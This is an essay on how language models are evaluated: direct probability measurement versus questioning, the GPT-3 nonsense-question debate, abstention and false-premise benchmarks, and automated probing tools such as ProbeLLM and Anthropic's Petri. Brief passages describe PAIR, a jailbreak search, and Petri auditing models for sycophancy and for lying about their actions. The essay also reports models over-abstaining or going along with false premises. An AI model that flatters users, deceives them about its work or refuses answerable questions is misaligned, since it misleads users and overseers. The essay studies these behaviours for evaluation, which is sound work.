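# Asking language models questions versus testing them with diagnostic datasets

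## What is measured when a model is asked a question

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers do not program a model's abilities one by one, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it can do. They commonly use two methods. In natural-language questioning, a person asks the model questions in ordinary language and judges its answers. The other method uses a diagnostic dataset, a fixed set of test items designed so that success or failure points to one particular ability.

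Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly distinguishes between the impressions people form by asking a model a few science or mathematics questions and benchmark datasets, which are curated collections of questions with an answer key. Kearns regards the informal approach as unscientific and hard to scale. Judging whether that is fair requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer and how that answer is scored.

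### From tokens to answers

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the models tested in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025), "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which its example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

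To write text, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. The pick is usually random, weighted by the probabilities. If a model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, it will write the wrong verb in about one run out of five, even though the correct verb is three times as likely. A single written answer is therefore one sample from a distribution, and asking again may produce a different answer.

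The same numbers give a probability for a whole sentence. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Because such products become tiny, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)

If a three-token sentence has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is their product, 0.01, and its natural log probability is about −4.6. A string's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, none of which can be above zero, so longer strings tend to score lower whatever their quality. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, had this problem with answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50", and for those they averaged over tokens instead of summing.

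A base model is a model trained only to predict text. When given a question, it may plausibly continue with an answer or with a list of further questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually add another stage that steers it towards the behaviour they want. The result is a post-trained model, the kind the public normally talks to.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a story task in which one character holds a belief about a colour, another knows the truth, and the model has to supply what the second character thinks the first believes. Guessing would score 50 percent. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 9 percent because it kept supplying the true colour, while the post-trained version scored 94 percent. Yet base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters could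 reach top scores when given an explicit scaffold. A scaffold may do part of the task for the model, so this does not prove that the base model had the ability all along, but it does make the 9 percent a poor measure of what the model can compute.

### One ability, four readouts

English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In a fragment like "The keys to the cabinet", the verb that follows must agree with "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned such fragments into a large test for neural networks, since choosing the right verb seems to require finding the subject and ignoring the attractor.

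There are at least four ways to get a result out of a model on this one fragment. Each is a different readout.

The most direct way to test a language model on subject-verb agreement is to feed in "The keys to the cabinet" and compare P("are") with P("is") as the next word. The model isn't asked a question. It passes if "are" is more probable than "is", even if a third word, such as "that", is more probable than both.

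Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compare this with asking a metalinguistic question, meaning a question about a piece of language. They present the fragment as a sentence in the prompt and then ask, "What word is most likely to come next?" They again compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", now as answers to the question. A model that performed this task perfectly would produce the same distribution in both cases, but training does not guarantee that a model will do this.

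A researcher can also give the model two numbered sentences, one with "are" and one with "is", and ask for the number of the better one. This is a forced choice, and the result is a digit. Or the researcher can ask whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is correct English, let the model answer freely, and grade the text.

| Readout | What the researcher records | What it requires besides agreement |
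| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct probability measurement | Whether "are" is more probable than "is" after the fragment | No instruction to interpret, though the general frequency of the two verbs can tilt the result |
| Next-word question | The probabilities of "are" and "is" as answers | Interpreting the question, and carrying a prediction about the fragment over to a later point in the text |
| Numbered options | The digit chosen, or the probabilities of "1" and "2" | Comparing two sentences, taking "better" to mean "grammatical", linking the verdict to a digit, and having no fixed leaning towards one digit |
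| Free text | A written answer that a person or program grades | Interpreting the question, knowing what "correct" means here, reaching a clear verdict despite random sampling, and wording it so that the grader reads it rightly |

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would have the same knowledge of sentence structure as any other model, but it could not answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" In practice, the extra requirements of answering a question may matter little when the sentences are easy. *Explain-then-Process* (2025), a study of grammar prompting, reports that a model asked to judge sentences explicitly was correct 98 to 100 percent of the time on several sets of subject-verb agreement items. Hu and Levy tested older models on a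 wider range of tasks and found that direct measurement usually did as well as questions or better.

### Construct, task demand and confound

Psychologists use "construct" for the ability or trait a test is meant to measure, as opposed to the score it yields, and "task demand" for something the test requires besides that ability, such as understanding the instruction. Here the construct is knowledge of agreement. Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while putting the same sum in a word problem adds a demand for reading without changing the arithmetic.

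*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1 percent require answers in a specific output format, which some models have difficulty producing regardless of their knowledge of the subject. The paper recommends testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

A confound is any factor other than the construct that could explain a result, and it can raise a score as well as lower it. Word frequency, for example, affects even the most direct readout. Michaelov and Arnett followed small models through training and found an early phase in which "is" almost always got a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject. A model in that phase fails on "The keys to the cabinet" and passes on "The key to the cabinets" without having learned anything about agreement. If the test contained only singular subjects,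 the model would score close to perfectly.

The content of a sentence also affects the probability a model assigns to it. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns a lower probability to the correct sentence "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and the model's probabilities reflect this as well as the grammar. Researchers deal with this mainly by comparing minimal pairs, two items that differ only in the feature under test.

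### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long separated what someone knows from what they do on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms competence and performance for this in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim", so the slip is an error of performance. An English speaker who cannot follow a Mandarin sentence, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

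English speakers sometimes make errors in subject-verb agreement, but these errors aren't taken as evidence that they don't know the rule. *Minimal Interference from Possessor Phrases in the Production of Subject-Verb Agreement* (Nicol, Barss and Barker, 2016) describes the classic experiment by the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller, in which volunteers repeated the beginning of a sentence and then finished it. After "The key to the cabinets", some continued with "were". Errors were rarer after "The keys to the cabinet", so the standard example in tests of language models is the easier of the two for people.

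*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which may seem loaded when applied to a model. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass a test without competence by cheating, or have competence but fail because of panic.

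They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. The first is task demands. The second is too little computation when answering. One experimental model can run its internal processing for more or fewer rounds, and its wrong answer to a commonsense puzzle became right because the researchers allowed more rounds. The third is interference inside the network, as when memorised answers to particular sums disturb a general method for addition that the network has also learned.

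An obstacle of this sort changed the conclusion in research on grammatical agreement. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on agreement in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few worked examples in the prompt, large models did as well as the people or better.

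A failed test has more possible explanations than a passed one because passing usually requires everything to go right at once. Suppose that a numbered-options question requires four things, including agreement, and that a model manages each of them independently 90 percent of the time. It will get about 66 percent of the items right (0.9⁴), but the score alone does not show which of the four is causing the errors. A pass, by contrast, is evidence that all four worked on that item.

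This asymmetry holds only if a model can't pass the test without the ability. Guessing between two options succeeds half the time, and a model may have seen the test items in its training text. Some items are also too easy to reveal much about grammar. When Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the common nouns of each sentence, it still chose the right verb form about 96 percent of the time on ordinary Wikipedia text. Sentences with a singular subject and an attractor as the last noun before the verb are a much better test of grammar. On these, the nouns-only network got 46.4 percent wrong, compared with 6.5 percent for the network that saw all the words.

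One worry is that talk of hidden competence can excuse any failure. Firestone's answer is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Infants who drop their toys seem ignorant of gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float unsupported, which suggests that their trouble is with motor control. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking. He never mastered its syntax, which strengthened the case that he lacked the competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more generally that a failure is compatible with having the ability only if something else plausibly explains it better than a lack of the ability does.

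Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because the network always computes the same distribution from the same context and extra time would not help it. The claim about time now looks weak, since models often do better when they write out intermediate steps. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence, and its responses to prompts as its performance. This is a useful working rule, but I would not call the probabilities pure competence, because they also show an agreement error that psychologists treat as a failure of performance in people. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) finds that in current models a plural attractor makes a wrong plural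 verb less surprising after a singular subject.

### What each approach offers

Questioning a model takes little effort and doesn't require access to its probabilities, which companies often withhold. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the option of obtaining arbitrary token probabilities from one of the models it offered. Questioners can also follow up on an odd answer or ask for something that would be hard to express as a comparison of probabilities. Linguists and psychologists can do this without programming skills.

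A diagnostic dataset lets researchers control what varies between items, repeats the test enough times to tell a pattern from chance, and has an answer key fixed in advance. Other researchers can also run it on another model. Datasets do not always have these advantages. Kearns lists some with wrong answer keys and some that leaked into training text, and only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

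The two approaches also overlap, since a dataset can consist of questions, as most well-known benchmarks do. In the same review, 40 percent of benchmarks used multiple choice for at least some items and 46.4 percent used free responses. How carefully to control the test items is therefore a separate decision from whether to measure the model's probabilities or its answers. A researcher can read off an open model's probabilities for a single improvised sentence, or ask a chatbot about each of a thousand matched sentences.

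## Questioning by hand: what conversations with models show

People who question a model by hand write each question themselves, often in response to the last answer, and judge the replies as they arrive. Between 2020 and 2022, some of them argued over what GPT-3's replies to nonsensical questions revealed about the model. Most of the difficulties with this kind of testing came up in that debate.

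### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI let a limited group of testers try GPT-3, then a base model. One of them, Kevin Lacker, tested how well it could pass for a person and reported the results in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). A base model only continues text, so Lacker began each session with OpenAI's standard opening of five ordinary questions and their correct answers, such as who was president of the United States in 1955. GPT-3 then did well on trivia and much of common sense, answering that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also gave straightforward answers to nonsensical questions, saying that the sun has one eye, that Lacker's foot has two, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

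Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense, and advised judges in a Turing test to ask a few nonsense questions. Lacker also warned that a different opening could change the model's behaviour drastically, since the standard one contains no example of a nonsense question.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, soon showed this on Twitter. Cammarata's prompt described a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 objected to questions of the kind it had answered for Lacker. Cammarata's explanation was that GPT-3 continues the text with whatever the AI in that text would probably say, whether or not it is right. Lacker's five examples had portrayed a speaker who gives a straight answer to everything.

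In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti wondered whether Cammarata had been lucky, and tried a longer version of the opening on 51 questions. GPT-3 objected to 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. It initially rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti then noticed that both examples in the opening that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the opening fixed the problem, and the final tally counts the hard drive question as a success.

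Sabeti also turned the nonsense examples from the opening into similar but sensible questions, so that "How do you sporkle a morgle?" became "How do you spackle a wall?" GPT-3 accepted only two of these eight. Resemblance to the examples was therefore a confound, though it can't explain all of GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 also accepted five sensible questions that resembled nonsense questions not in the opening, such as how many eyes a chicken has.

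The argument revived in June 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about whether neural networks are conscious. Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and for the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 supplied a time and a date. Hofstadter saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the model's flashy surface and argued that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. (The Channel question was an unlucky choice. In 2015 a Sudanese refugee had walked almost the whole way through the Channel Tunnel.)

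A LessWrong forum user called "rictic" replied with a one-line instruction telling GPT-3, by then a post-trained version, to answer questions about things that actually happened and to respond "yo be real" to nonsense. Before each question, rictic flipped a coin to decide whether it would be sensible, then published the first and only run. GPT-3's responses correctly separated the sensible questions from the nonsense. Other forum users had less success with their own questions. One got "yo be real" in response to a multiplication with many decimal places, and another got it when asking who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were.

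### Davis's sensible but unusual questions

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 might be separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense, which would fit those failures. Hofstadter's questions can't be used to distinguish these explanations because they are both unusual and nonsensical. Davis therefore tested his suspicion the same month with questions he wrote to be unusual but meaningful, such as whether there are as many Muses as planets in the solar system, or whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand.

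Davis also saw a flaw in the instruction, because in ordinary speech "yo be real" suits both nonsensical questions and questions that nobody could expect the other person to answer. Half of Sabeti's ten unknowable questions had received that reply, including what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Davis's version added a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that the model couldn't answer, and gave one example of each reply.

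Davis then published all 25 items run with this version. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to four of them, three of which were sensible questions. The fourth was about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. The model responded "I don't know" to 14. That was reasonable for the question about Muhammad's favourite tune, but less so for whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. It answered the other seven, five of them correctly.

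The sensible questions made it possible to count wrong objections. Lacker's and Hofstadter's nonsense questions could not do this, and a model that objected to everything would have passed their tests. When Davis reran some of the questions with rictic's wording, which did not offer "I don't know" as a third reply, the wrong objections remained, and the questions that had drawn "I don't know" now got wrong answers. The extra option had therefore prevented false statements and had not caused the wrong objections.

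Because the whole list is public, readers can also check whether a correct answer reflects knowledge. GPT-3 correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, but it gave the same answer for April 7. Its answers to this minimal pair of questions suggest that the correct one involved no knowledge of the date.

Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was certainly not reliable. A set of 25 questions, apparently asked once each, can hardly support a stronger conclusion. It also provides little evidence of how often GPT-3 objects when it should, because the lobster question was almost the only nonsensical one.

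### How much the instruction gives away

One commenter on rictic's post raised a different problem, which applies even if the model objects to exactly the right questions. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model should start with a very low probability that the next question is nonsense. Warning the model about nonsense questions raises this probability before it sees the question, and much weaker evidence then justifies an objection.

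Bayes' rule makes the difference exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. Being 80 percent sure that a question is nonsense means odds of 4 to 1. The commenter guessed that the starting probability of nonsense was about 1/3 with the instruction and 1/10,000 without it. A probability of 1/3 is odds of 1 to 2, so reaching 4 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 8. A probability of 1/10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999, so reaching 4 to 1 takes a ratio of about 40,000.

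| Starting probability of nonsense | Evidence needed to be 80% sure | Probability after evidence of 8 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 8 to 1 | 80% |
| 1/100 | 396 to 1 | 7.5% |
| 1/10,000 | 39,996 to 1 | 0.08% |

It is easy to find 8 to 1 evidence that a question makes no sense. "Obama" and "prime number" seldom occur together in a sensible question, and a program could detect that without understanding either term. To reach 40,000 to 1, it would need about five independent clues of that strength. An objection made without any warning is therefore better evidence of understanding than the same objection made after a warning.

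In Sabeti's counts, GPT-3 objected to 93 percent of the nonsense questions and 19 percent of the sensible ones after being warned about nonsense. It was therefore about 5 times as likely to object to a nonsense question as to a sensible one, or about 12 times as likely if the unknowable questions are excluded. Superficial clues could explain either ratio.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why GPT-3 answered Lacker and Hofstadter so earnestly. It depends on the model having given too low a probability to the questions being nonsense. If Cammarata was right, the model may have had enough evidence that they were nonsense and still answered seriously, because the speaker in the text would have done so. The instruction changes both how much nonsense to expect and which reply is appropriate. An opening that allowed objections but described nonsense questions as extremely rare would help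 to separate these two effects.

### What a success or a failure shows

The writer Gwern (2020) drew a general rule from experiments with GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed, Gwern could nearly always find a wording and settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine".

Chance is one reason for the rule. Suppose an ability shows in 20 percent of a model's answers to a question. Someone who asks the question five times has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of missing it. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes 14 tries, or 299 if the ability shows in 1 percent of answers.

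More tries do not help if the settings make every try the same. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that a model can then give the wrong answer every time, even if it would nearly always be right if it wrote several answers and kept the most probable. Suppose the first word is "The" with a probability of 0.6 and "Eight" with 0.4. If "The" leads to twenty different endings, all equally likely, each of those answers has a probability of only 0.03. "Eight" is then by far the most probable complete answer, but at temperature zero the model will never give it because it always starts with "The".

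Successes can mislead as well. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries, so rewording the question until the answer is right shows very little. A correct answer may also come straight from the training text. Lacker suspected that some web page discussed giraffes' eyes, so he turned to comparisons that nobody would bother to write down. GPT-3 then answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Published questions can also end up in the training text of later models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, LessWrong users reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples with no special instruction, but by then the examples had been public for months.

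A model that answers a question correctly may still not be reliable enough for its users. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4 percent, although sampling had shown years earlier that models had this kind of knowledge.

People also choose which conversations to publish. The same comment on GPT-3 includes a complaint that people like to share good samples, that critics like sharing bad ones even more, and that magazines had cited Lacker's post as proof of the model's stupidity. A blog post, *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), relays a typical example from the economist Gary Smith. Smith asked whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and GPT-3 replied that there was nothing to worry about. Smith inferred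 that such algorithms don't know what any of the words mean. This is a broad conclusion to draw from a few samples, and readers can't judge it without knowing how many other questions Smith asked and how the model answered them. Rictic avoided this problem by publishing a single run in full. Davis published every item from the main test, though not the results of the rerun with rictic's wording.

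Taken literally, Gwern's rule means that no failure can ever count against a model. It is more useful to treat failures as evidence that builds up slowly. A few bad answers to one wording are weak evidence, but if a model fails across many samples, several sensible wordings and reasonable settings, it probably lacks the ability.

### The case for free questioning in "Sparks"

The best-known defence of conversation as a research method is in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research. They had early access to GPT-4 and argued that standard benchmarks were a poor way to judge it. Its training data were secret and vast, so they had to assume the data included every existing benchmark. They also wanted to test how well it could combine skills from different fields, which single-task benchmarks do not measure. They instead invented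 new, difficult tasks and probed GPT-4's answers with further questions, an approach they compared to psychology.

Researchers asked GPT-4, for example, to prove that there are infinitely many primes in a poem where every line rhymes, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also had it draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. To check that it hadn't merely copied a drawing, they removed the horn from an altered version of the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back. It put the horn in the right place. This follow-up shows free questioning at its best, because as soon as the researchers had seen the drawing, they could devise a test that ruled out a particular alternative explanation.

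Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that the work was an example of large companies using the format of a research paper for public relations. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. Outsiders could not rerun the conversations, because OpenAI had not released the version of GPT-4 used, and they could not search the training data for similar tasks.

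Benchmark contamination was a legitimate concern, and using a new task does reduce the risk of a memorised answer. But it doesn't remove the bias that can come from choosing which examples to report. The paper reports failures, notably in arithmetic and planning, as well as successes, but a success rate can't be calculated from its examples. They are good evidence that GPT-4 could do certain surprising things, but not of how often it would do them.

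### From improvised questions to fixed sets

Researchers have since built benchmarks that put the same nonsense questions to every model. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is the closest to Lacker's conversations. According to the project page for *BullshitBench v2*, the current set has 100 nonsense questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They are subtler than Lacker's. Gostev used 13 techniques to create them, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Three judge models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial challenge or accepted nonsense.

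In early 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reported rates of clear pushback ranging from 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best models from OpenAI and Google at the time, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, both reached 48 percent. In May 2026 Gostev added GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Davis's 2022 test had the opposite limitation, since it contained almost no nonsense.

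*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. The answer may be unknown, out of date or a matter of opinion, the question may rest on a false premise, or the context or the user's intention may be unclear. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark also contains answerable questions, some of them paired with unanswerable versions. For three of the datasets, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted the information that came before the final question.

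The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and found that models declined to answer nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and nearly none in another. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24 percent less often on average than the models they were built from, although they solved more of the answerable problems. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

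In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more controlled design. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each with an option to abstain, and made a second version of each in which another wrong answer replaced the right one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63 percent of the questions that had a right answer, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points across eight models, and the increase was statistically significant for only two of them. A high abstention rate can therefore reflect a general tendency to abstain, whether or not the right answer is present. However, a model that hasn't learned an obscure finding can't detect that it is missing from the options, so the small increase is less of a failing than it appears.

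### Noticing a flaw and objecting to it

BullshitBench's charts label the result a "detection rate", but the grades depend on what the model tells the user. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, a blog analysis of 8,000 replies, describes one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then offered a definition and a way to score it. All three judges gave the reply zero. A search for similar explicit phrases found them in 194 of the 3,242 replies (6 percent) graded as accepting nonsense. The true share may be higher, since the same search found such phrases in only about a third of the replies that got full marks.

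Giving those 194 replies partial credit would make little difference to the ranking. No company's average would rise by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2. The grading is also easy to defend, because a patient who asks about an invented medical concept and gets a treatment plan is not much safer if the reply briefly mentions that the term is unusual.

Models that reason in writing before they answer give researchers more evidence to examine. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open models unsolvable mathematics problems and told them that they could reply "I don't know". In some runs, the models never reached a conclusion. When the researchers interrupted these runs and demanded an answer, the models correctly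 abstained more than half the time. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had asked them to explain why it was unanswerable.

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) ran what amounts to a controlled version of Cammarata's experiment. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, correctly abstained on 47.0 percent of unanswerable questions. With a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain, that rose to 74.8 percent, and the model wrongly abstained on only 0.6 percent of answerable questions. It was therefore more than 100 times as likely to abstain on an unanswerable question as on an answerable one, though the ratio is imprecise because there were so few wrong abstentions. Had the instruction merely made the model more reluctant to answer, the model would have wrongly abstained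 far more often. The model could evidently detect most of these flaws but, without the instruction, often answered anyway. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) calls this difference between recognising a flawed question and acting on it the "know-act gap".

The gap does not explain every failure. Models seem to detect missing information more easily than false information they can use. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem left out the price of some items. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not work out the total. When the question instead added that Jones sells each item for $3, a figure not in the problem, the model multiplied by 3 without comment.

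Asking models directly whether a question's premise is sound helps little when the false premises come from real users' questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that models mostly judged such questions sound. On average, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions a soundness score of 0.93 and questions with a false premise 0.84. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a similar weakness in GPT-5, which flagged the false premise in 36 percent of 100 misleading questions about the news and answered 19 percent correctly. The study counted only explicit flags or corrections, so the 36 percent again measures how often the model objected, and it may have noticed more false premises than it mentioned.

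## Questioning by machine: models that search for other models' failures

Questioning a model by hand is slow, and a fixed set of questions such as BullshitBench does not allow follow-ups. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by having a second model ask the questions.

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write large sets of test questions, including some about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These sets were fixed once written. In newer systems, the question writer bases its next question on how the target (the model under test) has answered so far. A judge, usually another model, decides whether each answer is a failure. Over many rounds, the questions concentrate on what the target tends to get wrong.

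### How ProbeLLM searches

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for questions with a definite right answer. The system first puts questions from an existing benchmark to the target model until it has collected a set number of failures, which become the starting points of its search. The researchers used five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from dozens of academic subjects), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programming tasks), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

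Each further step, called a simulation, produces one new question, and ProbeLLM has two strategies for writing it. The "Macro" strategy looks for new topics. The software groups the questions asked so far by meaning, takes a typical one from each group, and tells the question writer to write about something different from all of them. The "Micro" strategy stays on one topic. The question writer changes a detail in an earlier question, such as a name or an attribute, to see whether the target fails again.

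To choose a strategy and an earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each question is a point in a tree, and the questions derived from it branch off below. The software gives every branch a score and follows the highest:

score = failures / tries + β × √(ln(tries of the parent) / tries)

The first term favours branches that have often led to failures, the second favours branches that the search has seldom tried, and β sets the balance between them. Suppose β is 1 and a parent with 12 tries has two branches. One has produced 6 failures in 10 tries and scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. The other has produced 1 failure in 2 tries and scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the software follows it despite its lower failure rate. If the target then gets the next two questions on that branch right, the first branch has the higher score.

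The budget was 100 simulations per benchmark, or 500 per target. When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, they cost less than ten cents each on average.

A search for failures is useless if the questions are faulty, so the question writer must supply a reference answer, which it can find or check by searching the web or running Python code. GPT-5.2 also served as the judge, comparing the target's answers with the reference answers. Five people with a background in computer science checked samples of the results. They rated 96.4 percent of the questions unambiguous and 93.6 percent of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with all the judge's verdicts they checked.

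Finally, ProbeLLM groups the failures. A model describes what went wrong in each one, and the software converts the question and this description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures end up close together. A clustering algorithm identifies dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned. Another model then reads a few typical failures from each group and some from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target got right, and describes the weakness the failures share. The correct answers are included to keep it from describing the weakness too broadly.

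The failures ProbeLLM found fell into much narrower groups than those from the original benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, the benchmark failures formed four groups of about 60 each, while the failures ProbeLLM found formed 19 groups of about 13. One of the groups for GPT-5.2 was about hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy, which few people testing a chatbot would think to ask about.

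The 12 target models answered between 31 and 90 percent of the generated questions incorrectly, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier systems, AutoDetect and PAIR, using Llama-3.1-8B as the target. AutoDetect infers weak topics from a model's failures and writes harder questions about them. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a question in response to the target's answers.

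| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

ProbeLLM produced the highest error rate every time, but the comparison was not strict. PAIR was designed to get models to break their safety rules, and the two older systems ran with different budgets and stopping rules. Huang and colleagues offer the comparison only as a point of reference.

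### Auditing by conversation

ProbeLLM needs an answer key, and no such key exists for whether a model flatters its users or lies about what it has done. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, looks for such behaviour by holding whole conversations with the model being tested. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral.

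Each audit starts from a seed, a short description of a scenario. The tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, reports more than 170 seeds, including one that tests for sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. From the seed, a model called the auditor invents the user and writes the target's system prompt, the instructions a developer normally gives a model before the conversation starts. The auditor then talks to the target for up to 30 turns. It can also invent the results of any tools the target uses, and if the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Afterwards the judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing particular messages to justify each score.

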